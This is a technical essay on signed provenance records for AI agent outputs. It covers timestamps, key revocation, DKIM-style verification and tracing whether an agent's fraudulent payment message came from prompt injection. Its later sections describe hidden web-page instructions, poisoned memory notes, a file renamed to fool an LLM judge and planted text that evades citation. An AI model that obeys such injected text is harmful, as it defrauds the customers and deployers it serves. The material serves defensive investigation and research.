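When B then revokes the key, verifiers who have only the signer's dates have no good way to decide which records to accept. If they reject every record signed with the key, B's earlier records become useless as evidence, and a deployer that regrets a message can disown it by reporting a theft. If they accept records dated before the revocation, the thief can put an earlier date on a forged record. Evidence of a record's date therefore has to come from someone who doesn't depend on B's key.

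One source for the time is a timestamping authority that follows RFC 3161, a standard from 2001. B's runtime sends a hash to the authority, which returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. The authority never sees the message. If its clock and key are sound, the token shows that the hashed data existed by that time. B should hash the record together with its signature. A timestamp on the message alone would show that the text existed on 3 November but not that B had signed it by then, and a thief could later sign the old text with B's stolen key.

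A transparency log is an append-only list that outsiders can check. Certificate Transparency, for example, records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The log is structured as a Merkle tree, in which entries are hashed and the hashes are then combined and hashed in pairs until a single value, the root, depends on every entry. To prove that a log of a million entries contains B's record, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, from which a verifier can recompute the root. In the logs that Figuera describes, independent witnesses also sign the root as the log grows, so the operator can't insert a new entry among last week's without being detected.

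B could also put the hash in a public blockchain, which is called anchoring. Brömme suggests collecting routine records in a Merkle tree and anchoring only its root to save cost. The anchor shows that the hash existed by the time the blockchain verifiably included it. It does not show who made the record, and the order of anchors may reflect fees and network delays instead of the order of events. An append-only log on B's own servers is weaker evidence than any of these, because an investigator would still have to trust B.

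All three methods establish the latest time a record could have been made. To establish the earliest time, B's runtime could include in the signed record a value that nobody could have known beforehand, such as the newest root of a public log. An intruder with brief access to a hardware security module could not then prepare convincing records for next month.

The message doesn't have to wait for the log. Figuera recommends submitting receipts in the background, and B could do the same with its records. But a record still in the queue when the key is stolen has no outside evidence of its time, so the delay should be short.

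### Which records survive a theft

In Sello, a verifier rejects a record if the registry lists its signing key as revoked and the log's time for the record is at or after the revocation time. Figuera chose the log's time over the signer's timestamp because a compromised signer can backdate its own timestamp but cannot change when the log added the entry.

Suppose that B releases the payment message on 3 November and logs its record the same day. A thief copies B's key on 10 November, and B discovers the theft and revokes the key on 20 November. The rule would have these results:

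| Record | Date in the record | Date in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's payment message | 3 November | 3 November | Accepted |
| A forgery logged before the revocation | 3 November | 14 November | Wrongly accepted |
| A genuine message sent after the theft | 15 November | 15 November | Accepted |
| A forgery logged after the revocation | 3 November | 25 November | Rejected |
| A genuine record that B logged too late | 3 November | 25 November | Wrongly rejected |

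The forgery logged on 14 November passes because the registry still listed the key as valid that day. An investigator might notice the eleven days between the forgery's two dates, but the thief could avoid this by dating the forgery 14 November. Figuera acknowledges this weakness and argues that fixing it would require a new key for every call, which has its own drawbacks. For records logged between 10 and 20 November, investigators need other evidence, such as the recipients' server logs, to tell B's messages from the thief's.

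Once B works out when the theft happened, it could ask the registry to move the revocation time back to 10 November. This would invalidate every record signed with the key in those ten days, both forged and genuine. Allowing B to backdate the theft would also let it cheat, because it could disown the payment message by claiming that the theft happened on 2 November. The registry should record both when B reported the theft and when B says it happened. Investigators should ask for evidence, such as server logs from the break-in, before they let an earlier date invalidate a record.

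Expiry times can cause a genuine record to fail even if nobody has stolen anything. The example record expires at 9:25 on 4 November. If the customer complains in January, software that compares the expiry time with the current date will reject the record. That check makes sense for a recipient deciding whether to act on a new message, but an investigator needs to know whether the record was valid at the time of release. The log's time is the best available stand-in:

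$$t_{\text{created}} \le t_{\text{log}} \le t_{\text{expires}} \quad \text{and} \quad t_{\text{log}} < t_{\text{revoked}}$$

The first condition should allow for clocks being a few minutes apart, and the second applies only if the registry has revoked the key. B's record meets both conditions, whether someone checks it in November or in January. If a record missed its interval because a log was down for two days, the investigator should treat its time as unconfirmed and look for other evidence. The delay alone would not show that the record was forged.

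### Guessing a message from its hash

If B publishes its records in a log, everyone can see the output hashes. This is a problem for short, predictable messages. Suppose that B's payment messages always have the same wording except for a ten-digit account number. There are $10^{10}$ possible messages. At ten million SHA-256 hashes a second, a realistic speed for one core of a modern processor, trying all of them would take

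$$\frac{10^{10}}{10^{7}} = 1{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 17 minutes. A good graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second and would need only a few seconds.

The nonce in Liu and Yu's record does not prevent this, because it is in a separate field and the output hash covers only the message. Even if the runtime hashed the nonce and the message together, anyone could read the nonce in the published record and include it in every guess, so the search would still take 17 minutes. Hashing them together would only stop a guesser from preparing one table of hashes and using it against every record.

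A secret random value does prevent it. For each message $m$, the runtime generates a fresh 128-bit value $k$ and publishes

$$c = \mathrm{SHA256}(k \,\|\, m),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two sequences of bytes. To test even one account number, a guesser would now have to try up to $2^{128}$ values of $k$. At a billion billion hashes a second, this would take about ten trillion years. Every $k$ must have the same length, or B could later move the boundary between $k$ and $m$ and claim to have sent a shorter message.

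The customer needs $k$ to check the message against the record, so B's runtime should send $k$ privately with the message. If B kept the only copy of $k$, B could block an investigation by losing it.

Another option is to publish only a hash of the complete signed record. The record's 128-bit nonce serves as the secret value as long as the record stays private. But anyone who receives the record itself, such as A or an investigator, can read the nonce and the plain output hash and test guesses at the message against them. If B wants to share records of short messages without revealing the messages, it needs a separate secret value that is not in the record.

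Figuera addresses the same weakness in Sello, where each public log entry contains a hash of the agent's access token so that the agent's owner can find the receipts. Anyone who guessed the token could also find the receipts, although their contents would still be encrypted. Sello therefore requires tokens to contain at least 128 bits of unpredictable data.

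## Checking reported content against a signed record

Suppose the customer who paid the stranger takes the message to an investigator, and B denies sending it. The investigator must then find out whether B's runtime signed a hash of that message. Many mail servers sign a hash of every message they send, so email offers more than a decade of experience with this kind of check.

### The precedent in email

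The email method is called DKIM. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (2011) sets out the standard. The sending server hashes the message body and puts the hash in a header field with its domain name, such as example.com. It then signs that field together with others, including the "From" line. The receiving server fetches the domain's public key from the internet's directory of domain names, checks the signature and hashes the body again. As with an output record, the organisation's server signs the message without the writer's involvement.

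DKIM was designed to help control spam, and according to its standard, it is not intended to give strong proof of an email's authorship or contents. Journalists still use it as evidence. *Ok Google* (2020), a post on cryptographer Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, recounts that WikiLeaks displayed the DKIM status of every email it published from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. In 2018 the Associated Press used DKIM to verify leaked emails linking a Russian lawyer to Donald Trump Jr.

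Green's post also lists ProPublica's 2017 check of emails from Marc Kasowitz, one of President Trump's lawyers, as a use of DKIM. ProPublica's own account, *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC*, differs slightly. The law firm's server did not add DKIM signatures. When the email reached the source's Gmail account, however, Google added a signature using ARC (Authenticated Received Chain), a related method for servers that receive mail or pass it on. ProPublica could therefore show that its copy matched what Gmail had received.

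Errata Security's *Yes, we can validate leaked emails* (2020) goes further and says that a DKIM signature authenticates who sent an email, which is too strong if "who" means a person. As ProPublica points out, the signature can't show whether the account's owner or somebody else with access typed the message, or whether an intruder had taken over the server. B's record has the same limits.

### The procedure

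The investigator can check the payment message in seven steps:

1. Get the original bytes. The customer should export the message with its hidden data, not send a screenshot or forward it. ProPublica needed its email as an attachment, because ordinary forwarding strips out the header fields that hold the signature.
2. Find a candidate record. It may have arrived with the message. Otherwise the investigator can hash the message and search B's public log for the hash, or ask A and B for their records from around that time. The log search fails if B publishes only hashes of complete records or mixes a secret value into each hash.
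3. Look up the deployer's key in the registry, under the name given in the record, and check that it matches the record's key identifier.
4. Check that the key and the record were valid at the time of release, using outside evidence of the date where possible.
5. Verify the signature over the complete record in canonical form.
6. Hash the original bytes, with the secret value if the runtime used one, and compare the result with the output hash in the record.
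7. Compare the nonce with those of the other records in the case.

The key in step 3 has to come from the registry rather than the message, because a forger could attach their own public key.

Liu and Yu's verifier makes much the same checks. A live verifier only has to decide whether to accept a message, so it can stop at the first failure, but an investigator should run every check and keep each result. If a tool reports only "invalid", the investigator can't tell whether the message was altered or the key server was temporarily down. The IETF standard recommends making the exact reason for a failure available. A November draft of a successor to DKIM, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), distinguishes permanent errors from those that may disappear on a later attempt.

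The nonce check needs a different setup in an investigation. A live verifier can store each nonce it accepts and reject any later record with the same one. If the customer's software checked B's record on 3 November, its store already contains the nonce, and an investigator who uses the same software and store will see it reject a genuine record. The investigator should start with an empty store, as Liu and Yu did for every check in their live test. The customer's store is still worth preserving, because the entry is evidence that the record had reached the customer's software.

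### What each result allows the investigator to conclude

| Result | Conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature, matching hash | B's runtime released these bytes, provided that it worked properly and nobody else could use the key | Why the agent produced the message, and who received it |
| Valid signature, different hash | B signed a record of some other bytes | Whether the reported message is a reformatted copy, an altered copy, a different message or an invention |
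| No record | Very little | Whether B sent the message unsigned, lost or withheld the record, or never sent the message |
| Matching hash, revoked key | B probably released the bytes, if outside evidence dates the record to before the theft | Whether B or the thief signed, if no such evidence exists |
| Two deployers with valid records for the same bytes | Both keys signed the same hash | Whether both released the message, and whether one copied the other |

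A match ties B to the message, but a mismatch or a missing record does not rule B out. Email shows how often genuine material could fail such a check. The Washington Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) describes an examination of a hard drive said to contain data from Hunter Biden's laptop. Green and a second expert, Jake Williams, used signatures to verify nearly 22,000 of almost 129,000 emails, or about 17%. They found no clear evidence of tampering but could not reach firm conclusions about most of the rest. For some of those emails, the newspaper relied on outside confirmation, such as Swedish government records about an office that Hunter Biden had rented.

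A rough calculation shows how little a failed check may be worth. Suppose that the investigator starts with even odds that B sent the message, and that only 17% of genuine messages would pass. A message B never sent would practically always fail, so after a failure the probability that B sent it is

$$\frac{0.83}{0.83 + 1} \approx 45\%.$$

If 99% of genuine messages would pass, a failure would reduce the probability to about 1%. A mismatch can therefore help clear a deployer that signs everything and whose customers keep exact copies. But B controls the signing and could choose not to sign messages it expects to regret, so an investigator shouldn't rely on B's own claim of a high pass rate.

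Email verification follows the same reasoning. Under the IETF's DKIM standard, verifiers should treat a message with only bad signatures like a message with none, because signatures can break through no fault of the signer. Verification can also fail because the key is missing. Domains change their DKIM keys and overwrite the old ones, which makes old mail hard to verify. ZK Email's *The DKIM Public Key Archive* (2024) describes a registry of past keys built to address this problem.

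Even many matches do not show whether any messages are missing. Bloomberg News (2025) checked thousands of emails sent to and from Jeffrey Epstein and strongly authenticated a portion of them. It found no meaningful evidence of fakery, but it did find evidence that some emails had been deleted.

### Signing somebody else's message

A stranger can't frame B without B's key. But company C, a third registered deployer, could hash the text of B's message and sign a record of it in C's own name, and that record would pass every check. C could even do this without the text, by copying the hash from B's published record. A valid record is therefore evidence that a deployer released the bytes, if its runtime is honest, but not that its agent wrote them first.

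C has little reason to claim a fraudulent payment request as its own, unless it wants to help B by creating doubt. It has more reason to claim something valuable, such as an early warning about a security flaw. Honest deployers can also have records for the same bytes. A may have passed on B's message word for word, or both companies may have sent a customer "Your order has shipped." The investigator should compare the recipients named in the records, the delivery logs and outside evidence of the dates. An earlier log entry for B suggests that C copied the message, but C might have released it first and logged it late.

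Under Clayton and colleagues' definition, a signing domain may belong to the author, a company hired to deliver the mail, or the operator of a mailing list. These parties have in common only that they had access to the whole message and could sign it.

Scientific publishing has a similar problem. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) call for signed records that tie the numbers in a paper to the computation that produced them. They require an independent service to hold the signing key, because authors with the key could attest to anything. B holds its own key, so its output record is only B's own statement. This matters less for harmful messages, since companies seldom have a motive to falsely claim to have released one. If the output reflects well on the deployer, the investigator should also seek independent evidence.

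Key substitution is a different trick, which reuses B's signature instead of making a new one. The attacker looks for another public key under which B's existing signature is also valid, and then claims to have made the signature. This is possible with some schemes, including RSA if the verifier accepts any public key it receives. Ed25519 resists it because the signer's public key is one of the inputs to the hash. The attacker would need a key $P'$ that satisfies

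$$sG = R + \mathrm{hash}(R, P', m)\,P',$$

and every change to $P'$ also changes the hash. Liu and Yu's format adds further protection, because the signed record names the deployer and the verifier accepts only the key that the registry lists for that deployer. C would have to present a record that says "Company B" as proof of its own signature.

### When the report differs from the released message

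People who report a harmful message often don't supply the exact bytes.

| What the customer supplies | What may have changed |
|---|---|
| A screenshot | It contains a picture of the text, so somebody has to retype it and guess at spaces and line breaks |
| Pasted text | Quotation marks, spaces and line breaks may differ |
| A file saved on another system | One system may end lines with two bytes (CR and LF) and another with one (LF) |
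| Text after Unicode normalisation | Accented letters may look the same but have different bytes |
| Text copied from a formatted display | Formatting codes and link addresses may be missing |
| An excerpt | The rest of the message is missing |

A single added line break makes the match fail. The IETF standard publishes the SHA-256 values for an empty email body and for a body that contains only a line break. In hexadecimal, the first begins e3b0c442 and the second 7eb70257. The values look unrelated, although the texts are almost identical. If the hash of the customer's copy doesn't match, the investigator can't tell from the hashes whether the copy has an extra blank line or a different account number.

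Handling errors can also make a message look suspicious. Ingebrigtsen (2026), in *What's up with all those equals signs anyway*, examined a release of old emails full of stray equals signs, which some readers took for a code. Mail software splits a long line by inserting an equals sign, a carriage return and a line feed, and the receiving program should remove all three. Ingebrigtsen attributes the stray signs to somebody converting the line endings to a single byte before running a decoder that expected two. An equals sign stayed in the text and the next letter vanished, so "cloven" became "loven". Nobody had tried to change the emails' content, but a hash of the damaged text would differ from a hash of the original.

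Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, allows two ways of writing "é". One is a single character with the bytes C3 A9, and the other is a plain "e" followed by a combining accent, with the bytes 65 CC 81. Normalisation converts one form to the other, and some programs do this automatically.

Agents often write in Markdown, which uses ordinary characters as formatting codes. B's runtime might send `**urgent**`, which the customer's app shows as "urgent" in bold. Text copied from the screen then lacks the asterisks. The app may also show a link's label but not its address, so a pasted message can omit the address of the site the fraudster sent the customer to.

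### Recovering a match

The easiest remedy is to keep the raw message. An app that receives agents' messages could have an export button that saves the released bytes and the record together. Signers can also help by signing the message in the form the verifier should receive, after converting the line endings and applying any text encoding, as Clayton and colleagues require.

If only an imperfect copy exists, the investigator can undo likely changes and hash each resulting version. Suppose the customer's copy has 20 spaces, each of which could have been an ordinary or a non-breaking space in the original. That gives $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible versions, which a processor that computes ten million hashes a second can test in a tenth of a second. The chance that any wrong version matches is about $2^{20}/2^{256} = 2^{-236}$, so a match after a million attempts is as convincing as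 a match on the first.

The same method can sometimes uncover fraud by the customer. If the customer changed only a ten-digit account number, the investigator could find the number B released by trying every possibility, just as an outsider can guess a short message from its published hash. If the runtime mixed a secret value into the hash, the investigator would need that value first.

A screenshot may be consistent with too many possible original texts to search. The investigator can then ask B to search its stored outputs for similar text, hash whatever B provides, and compare the hash with the signed record. A match authenticates the stored message, but the investigator still has to compare that message with the screenshot by eye. If B finds nothing, its search may have been careless or dishonest.

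Runtimes could also make the hash more tolerant. DKIM has a "relaxed" option that ignores spaces at the ends of lines, treats any run of spaces or tabs as one space, and ignores empty lines at the end of the message, but it doesn't normalise Unicode. The option is risky for agents that write software, because spacing can change what a program does. A record could instead contain two hashes, one of the exact bytes and one of a simplified text, and the investigator could report which matched.

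Excerpts need another approach, because a hash of the whole message is no use to someone who has only one paragraph. The runtime can hash the message in pieces and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. For a message with four paragraphs, $m_1$ to $m_4$, it would compute

$$h_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(0 \,\|\, i \,\|\, k_i \,\|\, m_i),$$

$$u = \mathrm{SHA256}(1 \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad v = \mathrm{SHA256}(1 \,\|\, h_3 \,\|\, h_4),$$

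$$\text{root} = \mathrm{SHA256}(1 \,\|\, u \,\|\, v),$$

and sign the root together with the number of paragraphs. Each $k_i$ is a separate random value that stops people from guessing the neighbouring paragraphs from their hashes. The 0 and 1 at the start, like $i$ and $k_i$, have fixed lengths, and they prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a paragraph.

If the payment instruction is in the third paragraph, the customer supplies $m_3$, $k_3$, $h_4$ and $u$, and the verifier recomputes the root. A message of a thousand paragraphs would need only ten neighbouring hashes. The customer's app has to save these values when the message arrives. Liu and Yu mention such proofs as a way to check one ancestor in a chain of delegation without the rest, but don't apply them to text.

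A genuine paragraph can still mislead if it is reported without the next one, which might read "Ignore this if you have already paid." The investigator can at least tell from the paragraph's position and the total number of paragraphs that others exist.

DKIM email signatures have an optional length tag that lets a signature cover only the first part of the body, so that a mailing list can add a footer without breaking the signature. But an attacker can also add text, and the IETF standard warns that the added text may completely replace the original in what the recipient sees. With the length set to zero, anyone can rewrite the entire body. A verifier for excerpts should therefore display only the exact text that the hash covers.

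The DKIM2 draft handles footers better. A server that changes a message must add instructions, called recipes, for rebuilding the earlier version, or state that nobody can rebuild the earlier body. If a mailing list adds a two-line footer to a ten-line message, the recipe is to copy lines 1 to 10. The verifier follows the recipe and checks the result against the original hash. A could include a similar recipe when it puts B's text in a longer message to the customer.

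### A genuine message in the wrong conversation

Suppose B's agent tells one customer, "Yes, the new account details are correct. Please pay today," and the statement is true. A fraudster obtains the message and its record and sends both to a second customer, who has just received a false account number. The hash matches and the signature is valid. The nonce doesn't reveal the reuse, because it is new to the second customer's software and Liu and Yu's prototype has no store of used nonces that verifiers share.

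Spammers have long exploited the same weakness in DKIM. They send one message through a respected mail provider, which signs it, and then resend the signed copy to many people. This works because DKIM does not protect the recipient's address, according to *Domain Keys Identified Mail (dkim) Internet Drafts*, a page from the IETF working group revising DKIM.

In DKIM2, the sending server's signature covers the addresses it is sending the message to, and the receiving server checks that the message's delivery address is among them. A server that forwards the message adds its own signature with the next address. A spammer who replays a message therefore either fails the address check or has to sign as an intermediary, which leaves evidence of the spammer's part in the delivery.

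B's runtime can get similar protection by signing the recipient's address, a session identifier and the message's position in the session. The investigator would then see that B addressed the message to the first customer, in a different conversation. For a reply as short as "Yes", the runtime should also sign a hash of the question that the reply answers. Without that hash, the session identifier is useful only if somebody has kept the conversation.

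If the person who reported the message is not the recipient in the record, the investigator still has to find out how it reached them. The recipient may have innocently forwarded it to a colleague who was dealing with another supplier.

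## What a signature shows when the agent was following injected instructions

Suppose B's payment message passes every check. The signature is valid, the hash matches, and a public log confirms the date. The investigator has good evidence that B's runtime released the message, but doesn't know whether B's agent was obeying the hidden text on the web page. An honest runtime signs whatever the agent releases, so a message that an attacker dictated gets a valid signature, just as a delivery notice does. Liu and Yu accept this limit and leave the prevention of prompt injection to separate controls that act before release.

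### Four histories of one message

At least four different histories could have produced B's message:

- Injection: the agent reads the hidden text on the web page and follows it.
- A malicious operator: an employee at B tells the agent to send the message and takes a share of the money.
- A model error: the agent confuses two entries in a list of suppliers and gives the customer the account number of an unrelated business.
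- A legitimate request: A's accounts staff ask B's agent to tell the customer about the new account. They are entitled to ask, and they believe the account is real because a caller posing as the supplier has deceived them.

In all four histories, the agent calls the "send message" tool with the same text, so the runtime computes the same output hash. The times come from the runtime's clock, the nonce is random, and the names of the deployer and the agent instance come from B's configuration. The parent field refers to A's original order, which exists in all four histories. The signature covers only these values, and none of them depends on why the agent made the call.

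The same point can be put in terms of probability. Let $m$ be the message, $R$ its valid record, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ any two of the histories. If the runtime signs everything it releases, $R$ is certain to exist in both, so

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid m, R)}{P(h_2 \mid m, R)} = \frac{P(h_1 \mid m)}{P(h_2 \mid m)} \times \frac{P(R \mid m, h_1)}{P(R \mid m, h_2)} = \frac{P(h_1 \mid m)}{P(h_2 \mid m)}.$$

An investigator who thought injection three times as likely as a malicious operator before seeing the signed record should still think so afterwards. However, a malicious employee who controlled the runtime could have sent the message unsigned, so a valid record is slight evidence against that explanation.

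Access tokens and the controls on supercomputing clusters have the same limit. Metere (2026) observes in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* that the cluster controls authenticate only whoever submits a job.

To separate the histories, the investigator needs evidence of what went into the model as well as what came out.

### Hashes of what the agent read

Liu and Yu's record has no field for a hash of the agent's inputs, but a deployer could put that hash in the optional attributes. Before each model call, B's runtime would hash B's standing instructions, A's order, every web page and tool result, and any notes from the agent's memory. It would then combine these hashes in a Merkle tree and sign the root along with the output hash. The runtime should hash the text exactly as the model receives it, because software that converts a web page to plain text may drop hidden passages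 or expose them.

B also has to keep the content, because an attacker can delete the hidden text the next day.

With both the hash and the page, the investigator can show that the planted text was in the model's input before the message went out. This also makes it harder for B to invent an excuse. If B had signed no input hashes, it could write a malicious web page after the complaint arrived and blame the page for everything. (A dishonest runtime could still sign a false list of inputs.)

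Planted text doesn't show that it caused the message. Most attempts in Dziemian and colleagues' competition failed, so an agent can easily read an injection, ignore it, and then make an unrelated mistake. If the hidden text on the page contains the same account number as the message, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But a malicious employee at B could have planted the text as cover.

The hash also doesn't show who wrote the injected text. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that if the page accepts public comments, finding the exact comment may lead to the user who posted it. If the attacker owns the whole site, the investigator has to rely on registration and hosting records.

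The investigator can use the retained inputs to test whether the hidden text caused the payment message, by running the same model many times on the original input and many times on a copy without the text. If the message appeared in 12 of 20 runs with the text and in none of 20 without it, that would be strong evidence that the text caused it. A single run of each would prove little, because models can respond differently to the same input. The investigator also needs the same version of the model, which its developer may have withdrawn before the investigation.

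Planted text can also arrive long before it has any effect. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, describe an attacker who emails an agent a tip about a "daily health-check". The agent saves a summary of the email in its memory, including the attacker's web address. Days later the owner asks for the health check mentioned in the email, and the agent schedules a job that reports to the attacker. Input hashes from the day of the request would cover the note in memory but not the original email, so the runtime would need a separate record of where each note came from.

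### Signed instructions and authenticated context

Another approach is to sign the instructions themselves. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose a system in which every prompt is a signed object with an identifier and a policy. The policy lists what the prompt may access, what it may not, and other limits such as read-only use. When an agent breaks a task into smaller ones, each new prompt includes the text and signature of its immediate parent and of the original request. Its lists of allowed resources $A$ and denied resources $D$ follow fixed rules:

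$$A_{\text{child}} = A_{\text{parent}} \cap A_{\text{tool}} \cap A_{\text{org}}, \qquad D_{\text{child}} = D_{\text{parent}} \cup D_{\text{tool}} \cup D_{\text{org}}.$$

The new prompt can use a resource only if its parent, the tool and the organisation all allow it, so no chain of prompts can gain a permission that the original request lacked. If A's order bars access to password files, the agent can't reach them by splitting the job into ten harmless-looking steps.

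The second part of the system, authenticated context, protects the agent's working history with a hash chain. After each tool call, the system computes

$$H_{n+1} = \mathrm{SHA256}(H_n \,\|\, \sigma \,\|\, \text{result}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the signature on the request to use the tool. Anyone who later inserts a false entry, such as "User has admin role", breaks the chain.

The poisoned web page would pass through all of this. B's agent makes a properly signed request to fetch the page. The tool returns it, and the chain correctly records it as a genuine result. The model reads the hidden text and writes a new prompt to message the customer. The agent's key signs this prompt, its parent is correct, and its policy allows messages to the customer. Signing the instructions protects them from alteration, but it doesn't make a retrieved document safe. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their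 method does not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions. They include an optional check in which a language model compares each action with the original request, which might flag a change of bank account as largely unrelated to ordering supplies.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system detected 100% of attacks with no false positives, but they give little evidence for this. They list 24 attack variants in six categories, which they call exhaustive, but they don't name the models or say how many times they ran each attack, and they promise the full evaluation "upon acceptance". Five of the variants rephrase a forbidden request in innocent terms. Detecting these depends on a language model's judgement, so cryptography can't guarantee it. For one of the five, they attribute detection to a vote among three models, but elsewhere they list such voting as future work.

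Even if each of the 24 variants had failed in a fair test, the result would be compatible with a substantial failure rate. The highest rate that would still give 24 successes in a row at least 5% of the time is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 12\%,$$

and this assumes that the variants are a random sample of what attackers will try. A list that the system's designers wrote themselves is unlikely to be that.

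Signed instructions are more useful for confirming the legitimate request. If A's key signed an instruction to tell the customer about the new account, the investigator can look into who deceived A. In Rajagopalan and Rao's design, the agent's key signs even the first prompt, so B could invent an instruction and attribute it to A. For the signature to serve as evidence, A should sign with a key that B doesn't hold. B could also require its employees to sign any instruction they give an agent, which would make a malicious operator easier to identify. If no signed instruction mentions the bank account, the possible causes still include injection, model error, and an employee who got around the rule.

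### Provenance tracking inside the runtime

Maloyan and Namiot's proposal deals with retrieved documents directly by having the runtime label everything that enters the system with its source: the channel it arrived through, the person or account behind it, and the device. Anything the agent derives from several items inherits all their labels. A memory note that summarises an email keeps the email's label, and so does the text of any tool call the model writes after reading the note. Paraphrasing an attacker's words therefore can't remove their label.

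A gate outside the model checks the labels before any action with lasting or external effects. It allows the action if every source is trusted. Otherwise the owner has to approve that exact action through a separate device, and the approval works only once. In the invented case, B's message would carry the label of an unknown website, and the gate would hold the message until somebody at B approved it.

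The gate is outside the model because warnings inside the prompt are unreliable. Maloyan and Namiot gave a model the poisoned memory note from the health-check example, along with the security warning that the agent software OpenClaw attaches to untrusted content. In 19 of 20 trials, the model still scheduled the job with the attacker's address. They don't name the model, and the sample is small.

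The gate is so far a specification. Maloyan and Namiot prove that it never allows an action with an untrusted source unless the owner has approved it, but the proof depends on seven assumptions. The most demanding is that every read and write passes through one of ten checkpoints in the runtime. They have built five of the ten in a test adapter, around the path of the scheduling attack. Nobody has yet deployed the gate, measured how well it works, or tested it against attackers who adapt to it.

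The labels would be more useful for ruling out injection than for proving it, because the gate treats everything in the model's context as a cause of the action. If B's agent opened 30 web pages before writing to the customer, the message would carry all 30 labels, and the investigator would still have to find the page that mattered. But if the message had only trusted labels, an outside injection would be unlikely, provided the runtime had missed nothing and the trusted sources deserved that trust. An employee's approval of the exact message would also show that somebody at B saw it before it went out, whether or not they understood what it was.

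### Approving the content in advance

The strongest protection is available when someone knows what the output should be before the agent starts. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, built a system for agents that sign documents and software. Before the agent reads any outside material, the operator registers the SHA-256 hash of the document to be signed, using a tool the agent cannot access. If the agent later submits anything else, the system rejects it in under a millisecond without calling a language model.

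In tests on three models that sometimes follow injected instructions, the attacks succeeded in 18.1% of 144 trials without the protections and in none with them. In 36 of those trials the attacker tried to steal the private key, which the hardware prevented. The hash comparison therefore accounts for the result in the other 108, in which the attacker tried to get a different document signed and succeeded 18 times without the protections.

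This method can't cover work whose result doesn't exist yet. If the operator asks an agent to fix a bug and sign the result, there is nothing to hash in advance, so the system asks a person to approve the signature. A language model judge also compares each request with what the operator asked for, but the tests show why a person is necessary. When the operator had asked for a signature on "contract.txt" and the attacker substituted "appendix_b.txt", the judge stopped the attack in all 60 trials. When the attacker called the substitute "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the judge stopped it in none of 60. The tests of human approval don't show how often a busy employee would approve a plausible fraud, because nobody answered the requests and the system blocked the signatures when time ran out.

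B's agent writes most of its messages in response to what it finds, so B could rarely approve their full text beforehand, but it could approve the most important parts. Sambrook and Sovio suggest fixing the amount and recipient of a payment before an agent reads the invoice. B could register the supplier's known account number at the start of the order and hold any message that contains a different one. This would also delay a genuine change of bank, but a person ought to check those anyway.

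If B's message matched a hash that someone had registered before the agent read anything, the investigator could practically rule out the web page as the source of the text. Whoever registered the hash would then have to explain where the account number came from.

### Searching the context for the cause

An agent may read hundreds of pages during a task. Even if B has kept them all, the investigator must still find the passage that prompted the message. Asking the agent is quick but unreliable, because the attacker can also plant instructions about how to answer. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to cite the passages that supported its answers in a test where attackers had planted false information. The model found 88% of the planted passages, but only 50% when those passages also contained the sentence "Do not cite this passage."

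An alternative is to remove one passage at a time and measure how much less likely the model becomes to produce the same output. This fails if the attacker planted the instruction twice, because the remaining copy is enough to produce the output. Testing each passage alone misses passages that work only together, such as one that gives Bob's favourite phrase and another that tells the model to output Bob's favourite phrase.

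TracLLM tests groups of passages in combination. With its usual setting, it works as follows:

1. Divide the context into eight groups.
2. Score each group by how much it raises the probability of the output when added to various combinations of the others.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and repeat until five single passages are left.

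This needs far fewer calculations than scoring every passage separately, but it still takes several minutes for one output.

AttnTrace (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is much faster. It uses attention weights, numbers inside the model that indicate how strongly each input token affects the processing of each output token. For each passage, AttnTrace averages the five highest token weights, because most of the others are noise. If several planted passages ask for the same thing, they share the model's attention and each looks less important, so AttnTrace repeats the calculation on 30 random selections of the passages and averages the scores.

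The table shows results for documents of about 11,000 words in which the researchers had planted a malicious instruction five times. Each method returned five 100-word passages. Precision is the share of returned passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of planted passages that the method returned.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 |
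| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Test each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 |

The recall figures understate how well the methods did, because some planted instructions spanned two passages. That left about six planted passages to find, so a method that returns five can't score much above 0.82. Testing each passage alone did as well as TracLLM when every copy of the instruction worked by itself. When the attack needed two passages together, recall from testing each passage alone fell to 0.14, while TracLLM's was 0.95.

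An attacker is more likely to plant one instruction than five. With one planted instruction, TracLLM's recall was 0.93 but its precision was only 0.24, because it returned five passages and most of them could not contain the instruction. This is a minor problem for an investigator, who can read 500 words in a few minutes.

Because outsiders can't see the attention weights of closed models such as GPT-5, Wang and colleagues ran AttnTrace on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to trace outputs from larger ones. For GPT-5, with three planted instructions, recall was 0.92, and removing the five passages AttnTrace returned cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. Llama's attention weights show only what influenced Llama, so the removal test is the more convincing evidence about GPT-5.

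These methods have held up fairly well against attackers who know about them. Wang and colleagues optimised planted text to produce the attacker's answer while drawing as little of the model's attention as possible. AttnTrace still found the text every time the attack worked, apparently because it is hard for text to control the output without drawing attention. Splitting an instruction into four pieces and scattering them through the document lowered recall to between 0.77 and 0.87 when AttnTrace returned five passages, but returning ten raised it to at least 0.88.

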